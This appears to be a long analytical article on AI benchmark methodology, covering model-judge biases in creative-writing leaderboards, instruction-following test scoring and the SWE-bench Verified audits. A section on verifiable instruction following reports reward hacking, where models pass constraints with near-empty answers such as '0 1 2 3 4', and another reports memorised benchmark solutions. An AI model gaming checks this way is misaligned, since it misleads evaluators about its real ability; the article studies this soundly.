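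EQ-Bench does not appear to have replied, but it already acknowledges part of the argument in its documentation, which the Japanese guide quotes: "The judge has its own taste & biases." It also warns that the method does not correct for a judge's preference for its own writing. Surge describes the judge as based on Claude 3.7, but *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaderboard has moved to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper reports that the rubric scores had been updated but most of the Elo ratings had not, which makes comparisons between models on the leaderboard less reliable.

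### Outside checks on model judges

Nobody seems to have repeated Surge's 43% comparison, but Sui and colleagues tested EQ-Bench's rubric on stories whose quality they thought they knew. Uncurated amateur stories averaged 45.8 out of 100, curated amateur stories 60.9 and stories from *The New Yorker* 78.6, which is the order most readers would expect. But stories that GPT-5.2 and two Claude models wrote in a single attempt scored between 82 and 84, above the *New Yorker* stories.

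Sui and colleagues think the rubric misses narrative tension. They had a model read each story sentence by sentence and guess the ending 100 times at each point. In the last fifth of the *New Yorker* stories, 61% of guesses were still wrong, compared with 22% for stories by leading models. This plausibly explains what is missing, but it doesn't quite show that EQ-Bench ranked the stories wrongly. The researchers relied on the magazine's reputation and earlier studies rather than asking readers to compare these stories. The magazine's writers also weren't responding to EQ-Bench's prompts, and following instructions is one of the rubric's 22 criteria.

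Three other projects compared model judges directly with people. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on pairs of pieces matched for length and free of factual and grammatical errors. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that 11 professional evaluators labelled the same pairs after eight hours of training. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) includes a small blind study in which one reviewer rated each pair. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit upvotes on stories by human amateurs.

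| Comparison | Texts | Human standard | Agreement with the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* | 30 pairs by models | One reviewer per pair, ties allowed | 40% |
| Surge AI | Answers by models | Expert writers | "As little as" 43% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Length-matched pairs by models | Professional evaluators | 53.9% on average |
| *LitBench* | 2,480 pairs by people | Reddit upvotes | 73% for the best judge |

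Surge's figure is low but broadly in line with the other results on writing by models. Results also vary widely by genre. In *Beyond Correctness*, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the evaluators on 72.0% of poetry pairs but only 21.7% of script pairs.

Model judges do much better on writing by people. The best judge in *LitBench* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Surge names as the basis of EQ-Bench's grader. The blogger philosophybear had a model rate 57 entries to a book review contest and found that its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with readers' ratings. Four of the five finalists were in the model's top five.

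One explanation is that amateur writers vary more in quality than models do, so the better piece is easier to spot. Another result from Fein and colleagues supports this. They trained their own judge on Reddit stories, and it reached 78% agreement on stories by people. They then used it to choose the best and worst of 64 stories that OpenAI models had written for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the story it had chosen as best only 56.4% of the time. Leaderboards need judges that can make these close comparisons between models.

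### What Arena votes reward

Surge also criticizes Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. It argues that voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and reward confident prose, tidy formatting and punchy phrases. They may miss continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Surge offers no data on how long voters take, but its argument is consistent with what is known about other crowds.

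Reddit readers seem to prefer longer stories. Before Fein and colleagues corrected their data, the more popular story in a pair was also the longer one 65% of the time. A model judge trained without that correction strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Judges trained on crowd votes can therefore pick up the voters' bias.

Paid crowds can be poor judges too. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares experts, crowd workers and two model judges on summaries. Both models agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests that many didn't distinguish between the criteria. Summaries are easier to check against a source than stories, so the models' advantage may not extend to fiction.

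Arena's writing ranking also looks much like a ranking of general ability. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compared three writing benchmarks with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Arena's creative-writing ratings, 0.77 with EQ-Bench and 0.47 with a story test by the developer Lech Mazur. MMLU-Pro scores therefore account for about three-quarters of the variation in Arena's writing ratings (0.87 squared is 0.76).

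Arena's writing ranking adds little to what an exam would already predict, which is a weakness by the standard of discriminant validity. This doesn't prove that Arena's voters ignore style, because more capable models may also write better. Schapiro and colleagues did not include Hemingway-bench in their comparison.

Crowds still have the advantage of being more like a chatbot's users than professional writers are. Most people who ask a chatbot for a wedding speech are not professional writers, and neither are their guests. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 131 ordinary readers as well as 28 expert writers, because experts "aren't always the representative consumer base". A high rating from Surge's judges is good evidence that skilled writers like a model's work, but weaker evidence that customers will.

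### How far expert readers agree

Expert taste is a good standard for writing quality only if experts share it to some degree. *HoWToBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.56 for agreement among its human experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the experts do share a standard, though they still disagree considerably.

Readers agree most about large differences in quality. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays by students and four models. All three gave every model a higher average score than the students, but two ranked Qwen2 first and the third ranked GPT-4o first. They also agreed more on total scores than on creativity.

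Benchmark builders can raise agreement among evaluators by discarding hard cases. For *Beyond Correctness*, professional evaluators scored creativity, style and emotional resonance on a scale from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same piece and the scores differed by at least one point. This filter gives cleaner labels, but it also means that a model judge's result of 53.9% came from pairs on which people could broadly agree, so the low figure can't be explained by choices that were purely subjective.

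### Length, ornament and machine-like prose

Model judges tend to favour longer answers, but length is sometimes relevant to quality. Hu, Song and colleagues' *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates a judge's preference into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which grows with length. An answer may win because it tells the reader more, which could be a merit in a report but usually isn't in a text message. EQ-Bench limits the effect of length by cutting every piece to 4,000 characters before judging.

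The evidence that judges favour ornate writing is weaker. Surge's examples show a judge rewarding excessive metaphor, but Surge chose them to make its case. Paech evidently considered this a real danger, since three of EQ-Bench's nine comparison criteria penalise clichés, showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. The Kimi story won despite those criteria.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a better measurement of model judges' preference for writing by models. People and a model judge rated stories by human authors and by models on 11 aspects of creativity, without being told who had written them. People found the two groups of stories largely indistinguishable and significantly preferred the models' stories on only two aspects, authenticity and elaboration. The model judge strongly preferred the models' stories throughout and gave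 all of them perfect scores on several aspects, including originality.

A judge's bias towards machine-like prose would raise every model's score and might leave their ranking unchanged, but a bias towards its own family of models would distort the ranking. EQ-Bench could have this second bias because its judge is a Claude model. In the scores from Sui and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 finished ahead of both Claude models, which rules out a bias large enough to guarantee Claude the win but not a smaller one. Self-preference is also easy to overestimate. A judge may wrongly pick its own answer because the two answers are hard to judge, and might have made the same mistake if another model had written it. A fair test has to compare the judge's errors on its own answers with its errors on equally difficult answers by other models.

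Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *HoWToBench* reports that model judges' scores correlated well with one another, even though some correlated poorly with people's scores. Judges that share a bias will agree, and averaging their scores will preserve it.

Consistency can mislead in the same way. In the 30-pair study, when researchers reversed the order of the two pieces, the judge kept the same verdict on creative quality 83.3% of the time and on following constraints 76.7% of the time. But it agreed with people on only 40.0% of the quality verdicts, compared with 63.3% of the constraint verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that benchmarks with model judges can produce high-confidence rankings that are largely noise. They propose checking how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric explains.

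EQ-Bench once published a test of judge models, in which each judge graded creative writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* lists measures for each judge, including its correlation with EQ-Bench's own scores and with Arena ratings. Agreement with other leaderboards is easy to measure, but it can't reveal a mistake that those leaderboards share.

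### WritingBench and the Mazur test

WritingBench comes from a team at two Chinese universities and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It has about 1,000 requests for fiction, papers, business plans, advertisements, lesson plans and other documents in Chinese and English. Each request has its own five criteria, and a model judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each. For an outline of a paper on energy use in buildings, one criterion is the rigour of the research method. Criteria this specific can test whether a document serves its purpose, but they are less useful for judging whether anyone would enjoy reading it.

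Whoever runs the test chooses the judge. The version of *WritingBench* in Inspect Evals, a library that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains, uses a small Claude model by default. To check this version, the maintainers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet both write and grade the answers. It scored 7.4 on samples of 200 requests, compared with 7.85 on the official leaderboard. The maintainers considered the difference acceptable, though a difference of that size could easily change the order of closely matched models.

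In Mazur's narrower test, each model writes short stories that must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motive. In the original version, each model wrote 500 stories, and seven model judges answered 16 questions about every story. Six questions covered literary qualities, including plot and originality, and the other ten covered how well the story integrated each assigned element. Much of the score therefore depended on following the brief.

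Mazur has since replaced those scores with pairwise comparisons. Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the results after the August 2025 version and labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The same models on different tests

Eight models appear both on Hemingway-bench in August 2026 and on the Mazur test's pairwise leaderboard from earlier that year. The table gives their ratings, with ranks among the eight in brackets, and EQ-Bench rubric scores from Sui and colleagues where available. The two GPT models ran at medium effort on the Mazur test and at default settings on Hemingway-bench.

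| Model | Hemingway-bench (professional writers) | Mazur test (model judges) | EQ-Bench rubric (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 (1st) | −0.71 (7th) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1046 (2nd) | 3.15 (3rd) | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1038 (3rd) | 3.34 (2nd) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 997 (4th) | 2.54 (5th) | 82.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 993 (5th) | 0.83 (6th) | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 980 (6th) | 3.63 (1st) | – |
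| GPT-5.2 | 955 (7th) | 3.04 (4th) | 83.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 915 (8th) | −1.42 (8th) | – |

The rank correlation between Surge's Hemingway-bench and the Mazur test is only about 0.1. They broadly agree about Claude, Kimi and Grok but not about Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Hemingway-bench's ratings imply that professional writers would prefer Gemini's answer to GPT-5.4's about 63% of the time, while the Mazur test puts GPT-5.4 far ahead. Both gaps are well outside the published error bars, so more comparisons would not bring the two benchmarks into agreement. EQ-Bench's rubric also puts GPT-5.2 above the two Claude models that beat it on Hemingway-bench.

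GPT-5.2 does better on a test made up entirely of fiction than it did with Surge's judges. The mix of tasks doesn't easily explain this, because Surge's judges found it strong on emails and marketing copy and weaker on creative work. More likely explanations are that model judges rate GPT's prose higher than professional writers do, or that GPT models are good at fitting ten required elements into a story.

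Results that developers report add little evidence of writing quality. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* ranks Grok 4.1 Thinking first on EQ-Bench's writing test, but developers supplied all 13 results in its table, and the table mixes Elo ratings with percentages. A related model, Grok 4.1 Fast, came 32nd on Hemingway-bench.

### What Surge has not disclosed

Surge publishes a handful of prompts with the competing answers and the judges' comments, so readers can decide whether they share the judges' taste. It keeps the rest private, which guards against contamination, but it could still say how many prompts there are and how they divide between fiction, business and everyday writing. A model that writes good emails but poor stories would rank higher or lower depending on that mix.

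The most important missing number is how often the judges agree with one another, which Surge could publish without revealing any prompts. Fable 5's expected 56% win rate over Gemini 3.6 Flash could mean that judges agree on nearly every prompt and Fable 5 writes the better answer on 56% of them. It could also mean that judges are almost evenly split on every prompt. A buyer with a particular use in mind could learn a lot from the leaderboard in the first case but very little in the second.

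Surge also doesn't say how many writers took part, how many read each pair or how it assigned pairs to writers. Hiding the models' names may not have kept the comparisons fully blind, because Surge's descriptions of model "personalities" suggest that experienced judges could learn to recognise some models. The judges come from a platform that also supplies human feedback to developers. If a developer trains its models on the preferences of the same people, those models may learn what scores well on Hemingway-bench without seeing its prompts.

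The published comments also need some caution, because the wording of at least one differs between two places. In Surge's launch post, the judge of the Kimi K2.5 story calls the writing "quite creative and original". The leaderboard has a nearly identical passage in which the judge calls the writing "brilliant" instead. Surge doesn't explain the change.

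## How instruction following is scored

Instruction-following scores depend heavily on the test, even though the skill looks easier to grade than writing because the request lists what the answer must do. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on three such tests. It scored 89.9% on IFEval, 51.4% on AdvancedIF and 37.4% on MultiChallenge.

IFEval uses a program to check answers, so it can include only instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The other two tests use a model to judge answers against criteria written by people, which allows more realistic instructions.

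### Constraints that a program can check

Google researchers released IFEval in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts has one to three constraints, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test. The constraints come from 25 templates covering length, keywords, formatting and similar features. A short Python function checks each constraint, so anyone can repeat the grading with little computation and get the same result. A "loose" version of the score ignores an answer's first and last lines so that a polite opening doesn't count as a mistake.

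IFEval tests whether a model obeys an exact formal limit, which matters when another program has to read the output, but not whether the answer is true, relevant or even coherent. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) that a model told to avoid commas could pass by writing nonsense without any. The criticism is fair, even though they work for Surge AI, which sells the alternative.

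A high score on IFEval is also weak evidence that a model can follow constraints outside the benchmark's 25 templates. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench to test this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that trains its own open models. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as using two statements for every question, and attached them to 300 requests from real chatbot users that they had kept out of public datasets. People then checked that each constraint suited its request.

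Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Ai2's own Tülu 3, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints.

The drop in scores alone can't prove this, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed only the numbers in IFEval's constraints. For example, they trained some models with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and others with the test's own range of 1 to 20. The models trained with different numbers did worse on IFEval. Both groups took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the gap.

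IFBench shares IFEval's main weakness, since its programs check only whether an answer meets the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models get full marks for nearly empty answers. When asked to include exactly five numbers in its answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three model judges gave that answer an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

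Among the leading models Yoon and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on obeying constraints tended to write lower-quality answers. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because odd constraints make good answers harder to write. But a model that refuses to write nonsense could rank below one that writes "0 1 2 3 4" on these scores.

### AdvancedIF

Meta's AdvancedIF scores responses with rubrics instead of programs. Surge's experts wrote the prompts and rubrics for its 1,645 dialogues. In 402 of them, the user makes one request with at least six instructions. In another 736, the model has to follow instructions from earlier in the conversation. The other 507 test whether it follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user writes to it.

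AdvancedIF reports an all-criteria pass rate, the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric. An example from He and colleagues uses a seven-question rubric for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. The model's answer has the right number of hikes, in the right order, with the times in the right format. It fails one question because the trail names are bold but not italic or underlined, so it would get no credit under AdvancedIF's rule.

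GPT-5 scored highest in the launch results with 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (74.7%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (68.4%), Claude 4 Sonnet (63.8%) and GPT-4.1 (62.9%). Meta left Llama 4 Maverick out of this comparison and reported its score of 51.4% separately, as the starting point for a training experiment.

### Keeping the prompts that a model failed

Surge AI's experts wrote the prompts while talking to a model that Meta supplied. Meta kept a prompt only if the model's final answer broke an instruction. Surge presents this as a strength in *AdvancedIF and Our Philosophy on Building Benchmarks*, which describes looking for the "weird" human queries that broke existing models.

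The filter makes the test more useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means that GPT-5's 77.9% is its success rate on requests that another model had already failed. Its success rate on ordinary requests of the same kind is probably higher.

Filtering can also distort the ranking. Suppose two equally good models each fail 20 out of 100 prompts, with 10 failures in common. If the builder keeps only the 20 prompts that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Running the first model again would raise its score a little, since some of its failures were bad luck, but it would still be at a disadvantage. The paper by He and colleagues identifies the supplied model only as "a provided LLM", so readers can't tell which developer this affects. If it was one of Meta's models, the test may be unfair to Meta.

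Faulty tasks are also more likely to survive the filter. Suppose 2% of the original prompts have a rubric that no answer could satisfy, and the supplied model fails 20% of the rest. Faulty prompts would then make up about 9% of those the builder keeps. Meta had people review each rubric several times, which should remove many of these. *ComplexIF* (2026), which builds a new test partly from IFBench's constraints and AdvancedIF's prompts, drops program-checked tasks that fail a solvability test of eight attempts. That filter left a few types of constraint dominating the test, so the researchers had to rebalance it.

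### A judge from one of the competitors

Meta chose OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, so an OpenAI model graded both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. Meta had good reason not to use its own model, Llama 4 Maverick. On answers that people had already graded, Maverick's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.515, compared with 0.723 for o3-mini. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. A version of Maverick that Meta trained to grade with rubrics reached 0.728.

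Of the five models compared, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and its GPT-4.1 came last. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, therefore can't have favoured OpenAI so strongly that all its models did well. A smaller bias could still matter, since GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro by only 3.2 points. With 1,645 dialogues, chance alone probably doesn't explain that lead. A second judge from another developer would have shown whether the lead depended on o3-mini.

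### What all-or-nothing scoring does

If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, its chance of meeting all *k* criteria is

$$P = p^k$$

A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time would meet all of them in about 68% of answers judged on 7.44 criteria, the average for AdvancedIF's single requests. With 9.81 criteria, the average for system prompts, that falls to 60%. The table applies the formula to all three parts of the test and shows how often GPT-5 would have to meet each criterion to get its scores.

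| Part of AdvancedIF | Average criteria | Pass rate at 95% per criterion | GPT-5's pass rate | GPT-5's implied rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex requests | 7.44 | 68% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 6.08 | 73% | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| System prompts | 9.81 | 60% | 72.8% | 96.8% |

Judged one criterion at a time, GPT-5 was probably weaker at remembering earlier instructions than at obeying system prompts. It scored about the same on both, but the system-prompt dialogues have more criteria, and so more chances to fail.

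In practice, failures aren't independent. Yoon and colleagues graded answers to AdvancedIF's single requests both ways. Tülu 3 met 70.4% of the criteria, so the formula predicts that about 7% of its answers would pass, but 27.7% did. Its mistakes were probably concentrated in the hardest requests, which left more of the other answers perfect. The implied rates for GPT-5 in the table are therefore likely too high.

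The two ways of scoring can also lead to different conclusions about the same answers. After Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu 3 to satisfy program-checked constraints, its all-criteria pass rate on AdvancedIF went from 27.7% to 28.4%, a change within the noise, but the share of individual criteria it met fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. A company that published only the all-criteria pass rate could truthfully report that training had not lowered the model's score.

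The scoring rule usually changes the gaps between models more than their order. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for Meeseeks, a test from the Chinese company Meituan. On the first attempt, o3-mini at high effort met every requirement in 58.3% of its answers, compared with 26.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over types of requirement, the scores were 83.0% and 64.7%. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 18, but the order of the models tested is almost the same under both rules.

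Wang and colleagues argue that an answer is usable only if it meets every requirement. That makes sense for a form that a computer will reject if one field is wrong, but less sense for a list of hikes whose headings aren't italic, because the reader could fix the mistake in a few seconds or ignore it.

### MultiChallenge

Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of long rubrics by having a judge answer one yes-or-no question about each reply. Its 273 conversations have up to ten turns and average about 1,200 words, and the model has to write the final reply. In one conversation, a user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, then later asks for dessert recipes. The judge only has to check whether any of the recipes contain nuts.

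Other conversations test whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first turn, edits the right version of a document, or stands by a correct statement when the user contradicts it. AI agents drafted the conversations by trying to make a model fail, and people then edited them. This took an average of 74 minutes per conversation, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch.

The simple questions made the judge much more reliable. Its verdicts matched those of experienced human graders about 94% of the time, compared with about 37% when it read the whole conversation and received only general grading instructions. The human graders failed roughly three-quarters of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have matched them about 75% of the time. With only general instructions, the judge must have passed many answers that the human graders failed.

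Human graders and the judge also ranked all six of the main models in the same order, with scores that differed by less than two points. GPT-4o, the judge for these scores, ranked itself last. A judge answering a narrow factual question has little room to favour its own writing. But Scale had to leave out conversations whose questions were too hard for current models to judge, so the judge's ability limits what the test can cover.

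Scale also filtered MultiChallenge by failure, keeping a conversation only if at least three of six named models failed it. Using six models spreads the disadvantage, but Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is biased against them. The effect may be large. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the six, scored 16.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than a hundredth of its size and was not used in the filtering, scored 16.9%. On document editing, the smaller model scored 36.6% and the larger one 9.8%, though that part has only 41 conversations.

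They argue that comparisons between future models will be fair, because the filter used only the older ones. This probably holds for random failures, but a new model may share its predecessor's tendencies and inherit some of the disadvantage.

### ComplexConstraints and the appeal of low scores

In January 2025, Scale AI retired its instruction-following test and published a new one, MultiChallenge. The old test had 1,054 private prompts, and three people graded each comparison. The 19 models listed in Scale's *Instruction Following* all scored between 79% and 92% on it. The best model on MultiChallenge scored 41.4%. The new test separated the models much better, but its conversations were public and a model judge did the routine grading.

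Surge AI made a similar move with ComplexConstraints. In its launch post, it says that leading models have largely mastered the kinds of instructions in AdvancedIF, and that "top models score under 40%" on the new test. By June 2026 the best score was 40.4%, according to Mehta and colleagues.

ComplexConstraints has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria. Many of the instructions depend on one another or apply only in certain conditions, and some go unstated. In one task, four members of a film crew have caught COVID. The model has to write a memo to the crew, list the sick members' close contacts, revise the shooting schedule and write to the company that insures the film's completion. It must not name the sick members in the memo or break union rules on rest. The rubric for this task has 33 criteria.

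This is much closer to professional work than avoiding commas is. But the criteria can't all matter equally. Naming a sick colleague would be a serious breach of privacy, whereas writing four paragraphs instead of three would hardly matter. With all-or-nothing scoring, either mistake could make the whole answer fail.

The low scores are also due in large part to the long rubrics, which average about 21 criteria. If failures were independent, a model that met each criterion 95% of the time on both benchmarks would pass 68% of AdvancedIF's single requests but only 34% of the tasks in ComplexConstraints. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a flawless model would score about 81%.

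Surge tries to prevent such mistakes by testing each criterion on the judge. The criterion's author grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks again. In one case, the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as breaking a rule against alliteration, so the author rewrote the rule. The procedure is sensible, but Mehta and colleagues don't report how often the finished judge's verdicts match people's. Wang and colleagues removed all subjective requirements from Meeseeks, and three human annotators found its grading 98.4% accurate. ComplexConstraints is harder to grade because it includes subjective criteria.

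Surge's descriptions of its tests are sometimes inconsistent. Mehta and colleagues write that the difficulty is "not artificially engineered", but they also describe adjusting it by trying the prompts on a leading model. They call AdvancedIF "independently developed", although Surge supplied its prompts and rubrics. When promoting AdvancedIF, Surge said that any benchmark with only single-turn requests was "measuring a toy version of the problem", but every prompt in ComplexConstraints is a single-turn request.

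The test also has only 75 tasks, so a score of 40% has an 11-point margin of error, the same as on the complaints benchmark. In June, the top seven models scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, so their order means very little. The 1,559 criteria don't narrow the margin, because each task is scored as a single pass or fail.

Larger tests have the same problem when the top models' scores are close. Scale Labs lists GPT 6.1 Sol first on MultiChallenge with 82.0%, give or take 4.2 points, and Gemini 4 Argon second with 78.7%, give or take 5.3. The ranges overlap, so Gemini could easily be the better model. The best score has also doubled since MultiChallenge launched, so the test has lost much of the difficulty that was once a reason to use it.

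### Whether the tests agree

Five models appear both in Surge's June results for ComplexConstraints and in IFBench results from a month earlier. Artificial Analysis ran IFBench, and Ai2 (2026) published the scores. For Claude Opus 4.7, Ai2 gives only a range that also covers two other Claude models.

| Model | IFBench | ComplexConstraints |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | 16.9% (beta version) |
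| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3–58.6% | 33.6% |

The rank correlation between IFBench and Surge's ComplexConstraints is only 0.2. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but some of the differences are much too large to be chance. Grok 4.20 leads on IFBench but scores less than half as much as Gemini on ComplexConstraints. Claude Opus 4.7 finishes last on IFBench but well ahead of Grok on ComplexConstraints. Grok still does well on IFBench, with Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%.

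As with the Tuesday Work Index, the scores show no sign of a large bias towards Surge's customers. GPT-5.4, a customer's model, has the lowest score of the five, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max is fourth overall with 36.0%, ahead of both Claude models.

The kinds of instruction probably explain more. A model can be good at counting words and still plan a film schedule badly. Claude may also have scored low on IFBench because it prioritizes answering the question over satisfying an odd constraint, which would count as a failure on IFBench.

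Effort settings may also affect the scores. The two GPT models ran at their highest effort on IFBench, but Mehta and colleagues don't give effort levels for ComplexConstraints. On AdvancedIF, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.5 points lower when it did less thinking, and longer rubrics would magnify such a drop. If GPT-5.4 ran with little or no thinking, that could explain part of the 34-point gap between it and GPT-5.5.

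Even two tests from the same company can rank models differently. Surge AI describes both ComplexConstraints and HANDBOOK.md as tests of instruction following. Muse Spark 1.3 led ComplexConstraints, but Surge lists it sixth on HANDBOOK.md, a newer test in which agents must follow long company policies while using software tools. It scored 33.9%, compared with 52.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

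## Testing agents on software tasks: the two SWE-bench audits

Coding benchmarks can run a model's code to check whether it works, which seems to avoid the problems of model judges. SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers introduced in 2023, grades answers this way. It became the usual test of coding agents after OpenAI released a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. OpenAI later abandoned that version and recommended a replacement from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation after five months.

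### How a task works

Every SWE-bench task is a real problem that programmers have already solved. Each starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, along with tests that check the change. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects.

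The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a set of edits that solves the problem, without seeing the tests. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests. Some of them failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, so they should show whether the patch works. Others passed both before and after, so if one fails now, the patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

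This method can fail correct fixes, because the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue is that the library ignores a setting called "copy". The programmers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see. A model that made the setting work instead would fail.

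### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

To remove tasks like that one, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers labelled each task, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another major problem.

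This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Unfair tests affected 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions affected 38.3%. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI picked 500 of them, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if OpenAI had mostly removed impossible tasks. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and published all the developers' labels, so outsiders could check its choices. It also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

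### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

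The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to improve the diagrams that pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library sympy covers one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and then failed because of the other two.

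OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, or about 82 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* misreported this as at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. Even so, 82 tasks is 16.4% of the full 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark.

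Those 82 tasks are also enough to explain the slowdown. A model that failed them and solved all the others would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI's choice of tasks also limited the kinds of fault it could find. Overly lenient tests let wrong answers pass, so most tasks with such tests would be among the 362 that o3 solved reliably, which OpenAI did not audit.

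### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new option called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

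To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the model to reproduce memorized details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the model produced. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

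Some of the examples OpenAI published are more convincing than others. Gemini's is the strongest, because the model reproduced both the description and the exact fix from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about missing usernames, and the fix it recalled also checked for missing passwords, as the real fix does. Claude quoted, word for word, the lines of code that the official fix deleted. But every model receives those lines with the task, because they were in the project before the fix, and GPT-5's question had described the change. Claude had evidently memorised some of the project's code, but the example is weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

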